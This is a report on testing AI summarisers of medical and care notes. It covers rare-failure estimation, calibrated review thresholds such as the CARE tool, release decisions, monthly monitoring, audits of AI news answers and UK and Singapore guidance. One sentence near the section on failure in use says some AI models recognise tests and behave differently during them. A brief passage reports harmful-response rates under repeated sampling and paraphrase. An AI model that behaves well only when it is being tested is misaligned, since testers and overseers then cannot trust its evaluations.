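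Summaries also take much more work to evaluate than most of the outputs Jones and colleagues studied. In their main experiments, they calculated the probability of a fixed sentence or keyword directly from the model, without generating many responses. In a more realistic experiment, they sampled at least 100 responses to each query and searched them for a keyword. Sampling 100 summaries for each of 1,000 notes would produce 100,000 summaries, far too many for experts to grade.

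### Sampling rare failures more often

The other method, importance sampling, makes the failure more common during the test and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to one particular prompt. They create an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, by changing its internal activity as it writes. They then sample responses from the altered model and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it:

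estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ [P(response from original) ÷ P(response from altered)] × h

Here k is the number of responses, and h is 1 if a response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the altered model writes 500 summaries of one note and 200 of them include an invented diagnosis. If the original model is on average 1/4,000 as likely to write each of these 200 summaries, the estimate is

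(200 × 1/4,000) ÷ 500 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. With plain sampling, the tester would need 10,000 summaries to expect even one failure.

Angell and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 313 harmful requests. For comparison, they sampled 10,000 responses to each request from the original models. Importance sampling produced similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and they report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. They also used it to estimate how often two of the models made up facts when asked harmless but leading questions, which is closer to making unsupported claims in summaries.

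Their results show that a single response reveals little. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely response to each request, only 1.6% of the responses were harmful. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests. Wording also mattered. Qwen2.5 7B gave a harmful answer to one question on spreading xenophobia about 2 times in 10,000, but it did so 45% of the time for the worst of 25 paraphrases. An estimate for one prompt or note therefore can't be used as the error rate across a hospital, and the tester has to repeat the procedure on a representative sample of notes.

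The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a hospital that rents a model from a provider usually can't use it. The altered model must also be able to make every error the original can. If the tester alters a model so that it invents diagnoses, but the original's problem is leaving out allergies, 500 samples may include none that leave out an allergy, and the estimate will then be far too low.

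Importance sampling can also focus on inputs instead of outputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered in a few versions. On one problem about coloured balls, about 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Kim and colleagues learned which values caused failures, sampled these more often, and weighted the results to estimate the overall failure rate. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs than sampling all versions equally.

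The gain depends on finding some failures first. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to detect within their budget. Wu and Hilton warn that importance sampling will probably give an estimate of zero if it is hard to find any input that triggers a failure. In their experiments with very small language models, importance sampling still did better than extrapolating from the models' internal activity.

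### Why rare failures must be easy to recognise

Estimates of rare failure rates are very sensitive to false alarms. Suppose 1 summary in 10,000 contains an invented diagnosis, and a model judge catches all of these but also wrongly flags 1 good summary in 1,000. In a million summaries, the judge would flag the 100 real failures and about 1,000 good summaries. Counting every flag as a failure would overstate the failure rate by a factor of about eleven.

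In importance sampling, one false alarm can distort the estimate just as much. A harmless summary that both versions of the model are equally likely to write has a weight of 1. If the judge flags one such summary among 500, the mistake adds 1/500, or 0.2%, to the estimate, which is 20 times the true rate. Extrapolation has a similar problem. If certain notes confuse the judge, their summaries will appear to fail most often, and the ten highest values may reflect the judge's mistakes instead of the summariser's.

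Contested summaries would cause even more trouble. In the test of 600, 7% of summaries were contested, which is 700 times the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10,000. If they count as errors (the strict reading), errors are common and the tester doesn't need a special method to find them. If they count as acceptable (the lenient reading), a judge that flags even one in a hundred of them would produce seven times as many false alarms as there are real failures.

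The methods therefore work best for events that graders can check against the source. Kim and colleagues could use a script because every maths problem had a known answer. A tester can set up a similar check by planting a fact, such as a penicillin allergy, in notes generated from a template with varying ages, drugs and doses. A script can then pick out summaries that say the patient has no allergies, and a person can check each one in seconds. The same approach can't estimate how often the phrase "heart problems" misleads a reader, because graders would first have to agree on when it does.

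## Setting a rule for which outputs a person must check

A summariser that makes too many errors to use unchecked may still be safe if somebody catches most of them before anyone relies on the summaries. The summariser would save little time if a doctor had to compare every sentence with the notes, so a hospital could use a rule that sends a doctor only the sentences most likely to be wrong. The hospital then needs to limit how often the rule misses an error, which is different from how often the summariser makes one.

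### Choosing a threshold

A model judge can score how well the source supports each sentence, but the tester has to decide which scores are low enough to need a person's attention. Conformal risk control, a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), chooses this cutoff so that the average loss on new documents stays within a chosen target. It has four ingredients:

- a **score** for each sentence, such as the judge's rating of its support from 0 to 1;
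- a **threshold**, λ, so that sentences scoring λ or less go to a person;
- a **loss** between 0 and 1, which measures how badly the rule failed on a document;
- a **calibration set** of documents in which somebody has already labelled the errors.

For unsupported claims, the loss can be set to 1 if a summary contains an unsupported claim that the rule didn't flag, and 0 otherwise. The method relies on the loss never increasing as the threshold rises, which holds here because a higher threshold flags more sentences.

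The tester picks a target α and uses the lowest threshold that satisfies

(n/(n + 1)) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration documents and R(λ) is their average loss. If the loss is always 0 or 1, this means that (misses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) must be no more than α. With 350 calibration documents and a target of 15%, misses + 1 can be at most 0.15 × 351 = 52.65. At most 51 of the documents may therefore contain an unflagged unsupported claim.

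In this invented example, the tester would choose a threshold of 0.6:

| Flag sentences scoring at or below | Sentences flagged | Documents with a miss | (misses + 1) ÷ 351 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9% | 74 | 21.4% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 58 | 16.8% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 49 | 14.2% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 40 | 11.7% |

The added 1 counts the next document as a miss in advance. If that document comes from the same source as the 350 calibration documents, it is as likely as any of them to be a miss. Even with 51 misses in the calibration set and one more for the new document, its chance of being a miss is at most 52 in 351, or 14.8%. (The full proof also allows for the threshold depending on which documents the tester drew.) With only five calibration documents, even zero misses would give 1/6, or 17%, so the rule would have to flag every sentence.

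This guarantee is weaker than an upper confidence limit. The 15% is an average over many possible calibration sets, so one hospital might miss errors in 13% of documents with its threshold and another in 17%. If a hospital had fixed its threshold in advance and then found 51 misses in 350 documents, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be about 18%.

### How CARE flags errors and omissions

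CARE, the tool that Bedi and colleagues released in June 2026, applies this kind of calibration to unsupported claims as well as omissions. It works in four steps:

1. A summariser, Llama 3.3 70B in the main tests, writes a summary of each document.
2. For the calibration documents only, a stronger model, GPT-5, labels the errors. It marks each summary sentence as supported or unsupported, and each source sentence as important or unimportant and as covered or not covered by the summary. A human-written summary of the same document guides its labels for importance.
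3. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, grades every sentence on the same three questions five times. Each grade is worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and the score is the average.
4. The calibration procedure compares the scores with GPT-5's labels and sets the thresholds. New documents need only the cheaper model's scores.

The reviewer then sees the original summary, with doubtful sentences flagged, next to the source, with highlights on any important content the summary seems to leave out. If the support threshold is 0.6, a summary sentence with grades of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 averages 0.6 and is flagged.

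Highlighting omissions requires two thresholds, one for importance and one for coverage by the summary. The loss here is the share of a document's omissions that CARE fails to highlight.

The two thresholds have to be set together. Suppose a threshold for importance catches 90 of 100 omissions, and the tester then adds a threshold for coverage so that reviewers don't have to read content the summary already covers. If 30 of the 90 omissions wrongly appear to be covered, the combined rule catches only 60. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated importance alone and then added a coverage threshold, the combined rule missed an average of 19% to 50% of omissions, depending on the dataset, against a target of 15%. The importance threshold alone met the target but left reviewers with more to read. For doctor–patient conversations, it highlighted 57% of the source, compared with 29% when both thresholds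 were set together.

CARE tests up to 441 pairs of thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with pairs that highlight nearly everything. The order is fixed because picking the pair with the best calibration results could favor one that did well by chance. A pair passes if results as good as those observed would have at most a 5% chance of occurring when the true average loss exceeded 15%. Testing stops at the first failure, and CARE uses the passing pair that highlights the fewest sentences. A pair whose true average loss exceeds 15% can be accepted only if the first such pair in the order passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The omission rule therefore comes with 95% confidence, unlike the rule for unsupported claims.

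This test needs at least 19 calibration documents, by the same calculation that requires 299 clean summaries to rule out a 1% error rate. If the true loss is 15%, a pair of thresholds has a chance of up to 0.85ⁿ of missing nothing in n documents, which is 5.4% for 18 documents and 4.6% for 19. With fewer than 19, CARE highlights the whole source.

Calibrating on more than the minimum of 19 documents saves reviewers a lot of reading. In conversations averaging about 50 sentences, CARE highlighted 34 sentences after calibration on 25 documents, 22 after 50, and between 16 and 17 after 75.

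### Results on five kinds of document

Bedi and colleagues set both targets at 15% and averaged the results over 100 random divisions of each dataset into calibration and test documents:

| Task | Summaries with an unflagged unsupported claim | Summary sentences flagged | Average share of omissions missed | Source sentences highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 12.2% | 14% | 5.7% | 29% |
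| Hospital stays | 12.5% | 14% | 10.4% | 62% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 5.7% | 24% | 2.0% | 26% |
| Discharge summaries from many notes | 12.8% | 23% | 9.1% | 66% |
| Biomedical articles | 6.8% | 8% | 7.4% | 72% |

The average risks were below target on every task. CARE flagged 83% to 95% of the sentences that GPT-5 had labelled unsupported, and sent at most about a quarter of summary sentences to the reviewer. Simpler rules did worse. With a default threshold of 0.5, the risk exceeded the 15% target in five of seven combinations of task and scoring method. Rules that withheld a whole summary when its support scores were low could meet the target, but they rejected 28% to 84% of summaries, including many with no unsupported claims.

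The omission rule saves much less work on the three tasks that compress the source most. A discharge summary draws on about 359 sentences of notes, and the reviewer must check 236 of them under CARE. In a sample of 16 hospital stays, GPT-5 labelled 279 of 1,808 source sentences (15%) as omissions. If that sample is typical, more than three quarters of the sentences CARE highlights on this task are false alarms.

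Meeting the target also doesn't show that the judge is good. When a small Qwen model replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge on two of the tasks, calibration met the target for unsupported claims by flagging every sentence. A better summariser may not reduce the workload either. CARE flagged 37% to 62% of sentences on those tasks when Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini wrote the summaries, compared with about 14% for Llama. Bedi and colleagues suggest that the judge rated more of these models' sentences as only partly supported. A hospital should therefore measure the workload with its own summariser.

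Three clinicians carried out 75 reviews of hospital stays and conversations, 37 of them with CARE, to test whether the flags help reviewers. Clinicians working without CARE highlighted 50.4% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled, while clinicians and CARE together highlighted 79.0%. A review took about 11 minutes either way.

The 79.0% includes omissions that CARE highlighted and the clinician may have ignored. The clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3%, and the rise from 50.4% could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without CARE, according to an automated check. The clinicians corrected flagged unsupported sentences no more often than unflagged ones (51% against 58%). All three clinicians were co-authors of the paper, and they used an earlier version of CARE. The study is good evidence that CARE shows reviewers more omissions,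 but little evidence that it improves the final summaries.

Reviewers may not correct every flagged error, so a limit on unflagged errors does not limit the total left after review. If a rule flags 90% of the unsupported sentences in a summary and reviewers correct 60% of those, 46% of the unsupported sentences remain, unless reviewers also correct some that the rule did not flag.

### Deleting doubtful claims or selecting important sentences

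Earlier methods used similar calibration to change the text so that nobody has to review it. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split GPT-4's answers into separate claims and deleted the doubtful ones. They scored each claim mainly by how often it reappeared in five other answers to the same question, then calibrated a threshold on answers they had checked by hand. No more than about 30% of GPT-4's original short biographies had no claims they counted as wrong. Deleting around half the claims raised this to about 80%.

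Deletion is riskier in a summary because it can turn a doubtful statement into an omission. If the judge is unsure about the statement that Mr Hall had four falls, deleting it removes a critical fact, while flagging it prompts someone to check the note. An empty text would also satisfy the guarantee, since it contains no false claims. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, the method deleted everything about a Colombian high jumper and left only advice to use a search engine.

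*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses omissions by building the summary from sentences copied from the source. A model scores each sentence for importance, and the method keeps those above a calibrated threshold. Suppose a tester wants at least 80% of summaries to keep at least 80% of the important sentences. For each of 100 calibration documents, the tester records the highest threshold that would keep at least 80% of the important sentences, then uses the 20th lowest of these values as the threshold for new documents. The chance that a new summary keeps enough important sentences is then at least 1 − 20/101, or about 80%.

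The resulting texts are long. With this target, the best scoring model removed only 37% of the sentences from company earnings calls, although just 10% were important. Kuwahara and colleagues also had a language model condense the selected sentences. These condensed versions kept important content more reliably than summaries written directly from the transcript, which met the target in only 55% to 70% of cases. But the guarantee covers only the selection of sentences, and the rewriting can introduce new omissions or errors.

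CARE leaves the draft intact and lets a person decide what to change. This suits summaries whose wording is open to dispute, but it takes up the reviewer's time.

### An average over similar documents

The guarantee applies to the average over documents like those in the calibration set. Suppose 90% of a hospital's notes are typed and 10% are handwritten. If unsupported claims escape in 10% of summaries of typed notes and 60% of summaries of handwritten ones, the average is

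0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%.

The hospital meets its target, but the rule fails on most handwritten notes. A hospital with enough handwritten notes can calibrate a separate threshold for them.

The guarantee can fail when the system is used under different conditions from those it was calibrated on. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated on shorter discharge records and tested on longer ones, the share of summaries with an unflagged unsupported claim rose to 17.5%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that deleting claims is also unreliable when the calibration claims come from a different source. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that even changing a model's temperature can undermine the guarantee.

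The omission rule also averages within documents. If CARE highlights 19 of 20 omissions in a note, the loss is only 5%, even if the one it misses is a penicillin allergy. On the three most compressed tasks, it missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of documents, while the average loss stayed below 15%. A tester could give serious omissions more weight, but Bedi and colleagues had no clinically validated weights to use. For a short list of critical facts, it would be safer to set the loss to 1 whenever the rule misses any of them, though reviewers would then have more to read.

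### Whose labels the guarantee uses

Conformal risk control limits only what the calibration labels count as errors. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as correct, for example, so their 80% doesn't mean that every remaining claim was an established fact. They note that the mathematics would hold whether the labels came from experts, crowd workers or an automatic checker.

In CARE, the labels come from GPT-5. To check them, two clinicians independently labelled 46 documents. The table gives the agreement on omissions for two of the tasks, using F1, which is 1 if two labellers mark exactly the same sentences and 0 if they have none in common:

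| Labels compared | Hospital stays | Doctor–patient conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician with clinician | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 with clinicians (average) | 0.80 | 0.66 |

GPT-5 agreed with the two clinicians almost as well as they agreed with each other, but the clinicians themselves disagreed quite often. In the conversations, one marked 27 sentences as omissions and the other marked 31, with 21 in common, so they disagreed on 16 of the 37 sentences that at least one of them marked.

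These disputes affect whether CARE meets its target of missing no more than 15% of omissions. In the 15 conversations, it missed 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, but only 3.3% by GPT-5's. On hospital stays, it missed just under 10% by either clinician's labels.

Unsupported claims raise the same problem. Across all 46 documents, most of which had been used for calibration, CARE flagged 88% of the sentences that the clinicians considered unsupported. But among the 15 conversation summaries, CARE missed an unsupported claim in one according to GPT-5's labels and in three or four according to the clinicians'. Three of 15 is 20%, which is above the target, though the sample is too small to estimate the true rate well.

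One conversation shows how hard it can be to tell supported statements from unsupported ones. The doctor told a heart patient that the nurse would see him soon. The summary said that the nurse would review his medications and explain how to take them, and GPT-5 labelled this unsupported. Yet it accepted a sentence about scheduling a follow-up appointment, which nobody in the conversation seems to have mentioned. CARE flagged both sentences, but the paper counts the flag on the appointment as a false alarm.

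Mistakes in the labels do the most damage when the judge makes the same ones. If GPT-5 wrongly labels a claim as supported and GPT-5-mini gives it a high score, the claim isn't flagged and the calibration doesn't count it as a miss. Bedi and colleagues simulated this by removing labels from unsupported sentences that the judge had scored highly. The share of discharge summaries with an unflagged unsupported claim rose from 12.8% to 27.1%. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini belong to the same model family, so they are likely to share some mistakes. Calibrating on clinicians' labels would avoid this problem, though the hospital would still have to choose which clinicians.

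Calibrating on the clinicians' majority vote would ignore their disagreement. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) demonstrates this problem for methods that output a set of possible labels. In a simulation with known true labels, sets calibrated on majority votes contained the true label significantly less often than they contained the majority-vote label.

Calibrating on every expert's label preserves the disagreement between experts, but several labels for one case are not independent examples, so the standard guarantee no longer applies. According to *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), the earlier method for such data guarantees only 1 − 2α coverage, or 70% when the target error rate α is 15%. The paper proposes an alternative that guarantees the full 85%. Both results concern sets of labels, so a tester can't apply them directly to flags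 on a summary.

A simpler approach is to calibrate separately for each kind of reader. Kuwahara and colleagues point out that a doctor and an administrator may care about different parts of a patient's notes, and suggest that each label the calibration documents and get their own threshold. Strict and lenient readers can be given separate thresholds in the same way. In the invented example with 350 documents, suppose that counting contested paraphrases such as "heart problems" as unsupported raises the number of misses at a threshold of 0.6 from 49 to 78. That threshold then fails the 15% target for the strict reader, who needs a higher one, perhaps 0.8, which might flag 27% of sentences instead of 14%.

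If the hospital can have only one rule, it can count a sentence as an error whenever either reader would. The 15% target for unsupported claims then protects both readers, because any miss under one reader's labels is also a miss under the combined labels. For omissions, the loss is a share of all labelled omissions, so combining the labels could hide a high miss rate for one reader. The hospital should therefore check each reader's omission rate separately.

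## Deciding on release and testing again in use

An upper limit on the error rate helps with a release decision only if somebody has already decided how many errors to accept. IMDA advises organisations to set this threshold before they test. It gives no universal figure, because a medical diagnosis tool has to be more accurate than one that answers general customer enquiries. Setting the threshold early stops a team from choosing whatever error rate its system achieved.

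Suppose a council wants to summarise care notes like Mr Hall's. Before testing, it decides that at most 2% of summaries may omit or distort a critical fact. It also decides to compare this tolerance with the 95% upper limit, not with the observed error rate. It then grades three random samples:

| Kind of note | Summaries graded | Wrong | Upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 400 | 2 | 1.6% | Release |
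| Handwritten | 100 | 4 | 8.9% | Have a person check every summary, or exclude these notes |
| Translated | 40 | 0 | 7.2% | Withhold until the council has graded more |

The translated notes produced no errors, but 40 summaries are too few to rule out an error rate above 2%. Ruling that out would take 149 summaries without an error. The council is also calculating three limits, so the chance that at least one is below the true rate is up to 14%. A higher confidence level for each limit would reduce this risk.

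For the handwritten notes, reviewers would have to remove about 78% of the errors to lower the limit to 2%. If 46% of the errors remained after review, as in the earlier example, up to about 4% of summaries could still be wrong. The council would need someone to compare every handwritten note with its summary, and would have to measure how many errors that person misses.

A severe failure can justify holding back a system whose error rate is acceptable. Suppose the testers find that the summariser drops any allergy that appears in a table. The limit for typed notes could still be 1.6%, because few notes contain tables, but a missed allergy could kill someone. The council could exclude notes with tables until the vendor fixes the fault, then test the new version on fresh notes in case the fix has caused other errors. It could also set a lower tolerance for such failures, but ruling out a rate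 of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean summaries, or about 250 hours of an expert's time. A script that checks for planted allergies would take much less expert time.

The council also has to decide in advance whether contested summaries count as errors. Suppose ten more summaries of typed notes contain a disputed paraphrase of a critical fact. The system passes if these are not counted as errors, but counting them brings the total to 12 errors in 400 and the upper limit to 4.8%, so it fails. If the council chose how to count them after seeing these figures, it would in effect be deciding whether the system passes. The council could still restrict the summaries to care managers who understand the paraphrases and keep them from families who might not.

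A 2% tolerance may be too strict if social workers' own summaries lose a critical fact 4% of the time. Rejecting the system would then leave people with worse summaries. But social workers may each make different mistakes, while a summariser can make the same mistake in every note of a certain kind. The council should therefore compare the types of error as well as the totals.

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for the UK public sector, gives the release decision to senior responsible owners and governance boards. Teams write down targets, such as the maximum acceptable error rate, at the planning stage. This makes it harder to relax them later without anyone noticing.

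### What a test report has to state

An outsider can judge the council's result only by knowing how the council got it. For the typed notes, the report might contain these entries:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of an error | A summary is wrong if it omits or distorts a critical fact. An appendix lists the critical facts and the date a social worker chose them. |
| Source of the cases | A random sample of 400 from all the typed notes that arrived in March |
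| Contested share | 10 summaries (2.5%). The error rate is 0.5% if they count as acceptable and 3% if they count as wrong. |
| Graders | Two social workers from another council graded every summary separately. They disagreed on 16. |
| Repeats | One summary per note. A second run of 50 notes changed one verdict. |
| Model version | The model's name and release date, the full prompt, the settings and the dates of the test |
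| Untested conditions | Files longer than 40 pages, planted instructions, and readers other than care managers |

A vendor might shorten all this to "99.5% accurate", which would be true of 2 errors in 400 summaries, 1 in 200 or 10 in 2,000. The upper limits for these three results are 1.6%, 2.3% and 0.8%, so only the test of 200 would fail the council's tolerance. A release decision therefore needs the number of cases as well as the percentage.

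Vendors may be reluctant to list untested conditions because the list makes a product look weaker than a competitor's. A buyer can remove much of that disadvantage by asking every vendor for such a list. A hospital can publish its error definition and counts without releasing any patient's notes, so confidential source documents are not a good reason to withhold the rest of the report.

### Why a good result can fail in use

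The incoming documents may change. For example, Bedi and colleagues' review thresholds missed their target when the discharge records were longer than those used for calibration. A council can watch for such changes by recording the length, format and origin of incoming notes and comparing them with the test sample.

The model may also change without notice, as the hypertension researchers worried. Organisations can fail to respond even to changes they know about. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, found that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their AI systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

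A team can also accidentally tune its system to the test. Suppose it tries 20 prompts on the same 200 notes, and every prompt has a true error rate of 10%. With the mix of easy and difficult notes from the earlier example, the best-scoring prompt will typically make only about 15 errors, or 7.5%. The team would report an improvement that was entirely due to chance. Testing the chosen prompt on new notes would show an error rate of around 10%.

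Reviewers may stop checking carefully when errors are rare. If 2% of summaries are wrong, a social worker who reviews 20 a day will see an error about once every two and a half days. In the CARE study, flags did not lead clinicians to correct more unsupported sentences, but the study was too small and short to show whether attention fades over months. The FCA advises firms to keep human oversight meaningful and not treat it as a box-ticking exercise, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). Firms need some way to measure whether they are doing this.

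Finally, some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so good behaviour in testing may not continue in use.

### Checks on AI news in public use

Audits of released products can find errors that developers missed or accepted. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. Participants evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to the companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC. The assistants were answering questions rather than summarising a document supplied by the user, but their answers condensed news reports, and many different answers to the same question could be acceptable.

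The audit produced several error rates for the same answers. ASIS International gives the share with any problem, and *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives the others:

| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one problem, including less serious ones | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major accuracy error, such as an invented detail or outdated information | 20% |

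The 45% includes answers that may be accurate but have serious sourcing problems, such as crediting the wrong outlet, so "nearly half contain an error" is a loose description of these results. The 20% is a better measure of how often an assistant gets the news badly wrong, though a broadcaster worried about its reputation has good reason to care about the 31% with sourcing problems as well.

The average also hides large differences between assistants. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

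If the 3,000 answers were independent, the 45% would have a margin of error of only about 2 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably larger because, as DW reports, the broadcasters asked all four assistants shared questions, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", so one unusually difficult question could produce errors in many answers.

Grading adds uncertainty that a larger sample would not remove. The journalists had to judge whether an issue was significant, and careful journalists can disagree about matters covered in the full EBU and BBC report, such as editorialising and missing context. The 45% figure doesn't measure how often two journalists would have graded the same answer differently. If each country's journalists graded only answers in their own language, a difference between languages could also come from how strictly the journalists graded. Having people in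 two countries grade some of the same answers would help to show how much of the difference came from the grading.

The graders also worked for organisations with an interest in the outcome. Broadcasters supply much of the news that the assistants use, and EBU (2025) reports that the union and its members were pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity. That interest is a reason to have outsiders regrade a sample, though it doesn't make the verdicts wrong, and journalists are well placed to spot errors in news.

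The BBC's earlier February 2025 study found significant issues in 51% of answers. Nearly a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. ASIS International compares the 51% with 37% in the later audit and treats the drop as an improvement. But 45% of all answers in the later audit had significant issues, so the 37% must describe only some of them, probably the BBC's share, because the full report compares two rounds of BBC research. If so, the assistants seem to have improved on the BBC's questions, though the news stories had also changed and may have been easier.

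The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Regular audits would be valuable because companies have since replaced the models behind these assistants, and the 2025 error rates may not apply to the new ones.

A company may have to act before anyone has measured an error rate, as Apple did with its news summaries. In December 2024, an Apple feature that condensed phone notifications combined several BBC alerts into one summary. The summary wrongly stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of an American health insurer, had shot himself. It appeared under the BBC's name, and the BBC complained. In January 2025, Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps but kept it for others.

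Apple restricted its system instead of withholding it, to use the terms of the council's decision. Public criticism of the feature was based on a few serious errors, so even a low average error rate would have been a weak defense. A false report of a suicide attempt can do more harm than many clumsy summaries of group chats, and readers had little reason to open the full story and check.

### What official guidance asks for

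Official guidance covers much of the testing process but barely addresses disputed outputs. Besides IMDA's guidelines and the UK public-sector framework, there is a parliamentary recommendation in the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October. It had promised these in response to the committee, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

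| Source of the guidance | What it asks for | Is it binding? | Does it address subjective outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Identify risks, set thresholds, test before release and keep monitoring | No, it is voluntary | Partly. Each organisation sets its own standard of accuracy. |
| UK public-sector framework | Set targets at the start, test in proportion to the risk, and retest after changes | No, departments can adapt it | Partly. It recognises that generative AI has open-ended outputs. |
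| Treasury Committee | AI-specific stress tests of the financial system | No, it is a recommendation | No |
| FCA | Test AI systems, monitor outcomes and keep fallback options | It adds no new rules, but existing duties still apply | Partly. Firms should test whether consumers understand AI outputs. |

IMDA covers summarisation tools. It defines hallucination and inaccuracy as incorrect or fabricated output, judged against universal facts or specific sources such as company policies. This works well for a wrong date but doesn't settle whether "heart problems" is a fair paraphrase. The public benchmarks it lists for this risk cover Singapore's law and general facts about Singapore and Southeast Asia, so a team testing summaries would have to design its own test. IMDA acknowledges that there is no straightforward way to decide whether results are good enough.

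Under the UK framework, tests should be more rigorous where an error could do more harm, possibly with an external audit for high-risk systems. Testers of generative AI should check whether outputs are appropriate as well as accurate. But most of the framework's example performance measures, such as accuracy and precision, require each item to have a correct label. A team could follow the framework closely and still report a single error rate without showing which summaries were contested.

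The Treasury Committee used the term "stress test" differently. It wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI, much as the American tests of 2009 examined whether banks could survive a downturn. Such a test could show how banks would cope if AI trading systems all sold at once, but not whether a bank's summariser omits an important warning from a customer's file.

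The Treasury Committee published the replies on 16 April in *AI in financial services* (2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied for the Bank in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She agreed that stress tests are valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank would use scenario analysis to make sure its broader stress tests covered a wide range of AI outcomes, and it was adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests. It was also working on simulations of AI trading agents to learn when they might all act alike and make a crisis worse.

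Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank now plans to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, which examines how financial institutions would respond to sophisticated cyber incidents.

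The Bank uses AI assistants for tasks that include summarisation. Breeden credits them with productivity gains but gives no error rates, which is not surprising in a letter about risks to the financial system. A reader therefore can't tell from it how well the Bank's own summaries would do in the tests described here.

The other replies relied mostly on existing rules and programmes. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury pointed out that firms must already manage the risks of the technology they use. The FCA described its service for experimenting with AI on real-world data, and its work with firms on the uses of AI and the relative accuracy of different generative models.

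The FCA's October examples are the most useful of these documents for judging subjective outputs. The FCA criticised firms that assumed their AI outputs were clear without testing whether different groups of consumers understood them. Another firm used AI to reword its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. There was no answer key for clarity, so the firm asked the kind of people who would read the replies. The council could similarly ask families what they think "heart problems" means.

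Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the FCA's publication creates no new regulatory expectations. But firms remain responsible under existing rules for what happens to their customers, so a misleading AI summary could put a firm in breach of those rules.

### Grading a sample every month

The simplest way to monitor a released summariser is to grade a random sample of its outputs each month. The sample has to come from all the summaries, because readers don't complain about errors they don't notice. A family can't complain that a summary left out a fall if they never see the original note. Graders should use the same error definition as in the release test and count contested summaries separately.

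Suppose the council grades 200 summaries of typed notes a month, which takes about 17 hours at 5 minutes each. At release, 20 of the 400 typed-note summaries (5%) contained some kind of error, most of them minor. If nothing changes, the council should expect about 10 errors in a monthly sample, but chance alone will often produce 7 or 13. It therefore needs a trigger, such as investigating whenever it finds 18 or more:

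| True error rate | Chance of 18 or more errors in one month | Chance of this at least once in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 1% | 4% |
| 7% | 17% | 42% |
| 8% | 34% | 71% |
| 10% | 72% | 98% |
| 15% | over 99% | over 99% |

A monthly sample of 200 will usually detect a doubling of the error rate but miss a rise from 5% to 7%. Lowering the trigger to 16 errors would catch smaller changes, but it would raise the chance of at least one false alarm in a year from about 14% to 42%. Staff who investigate too many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. The council could instead pool three months of samples and investigate if it finds 43 or more errors in 600 summaries. That gives nearly an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8%, with about the same risk of a false alarm as the monthly trigger of 18.

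Testers should compare each month's result with the release test, not just with the previous month's. If the error rate rises by half a point a month, no single step will look unusual, yet the rate will double from 5% to 10% in ten months. The release figure is also uncertain. With 20 errors in 400 summaries, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 3.1% to 7.6%. If it was 7%, the trigger would go off in about one month in six even though the rate had not changed.

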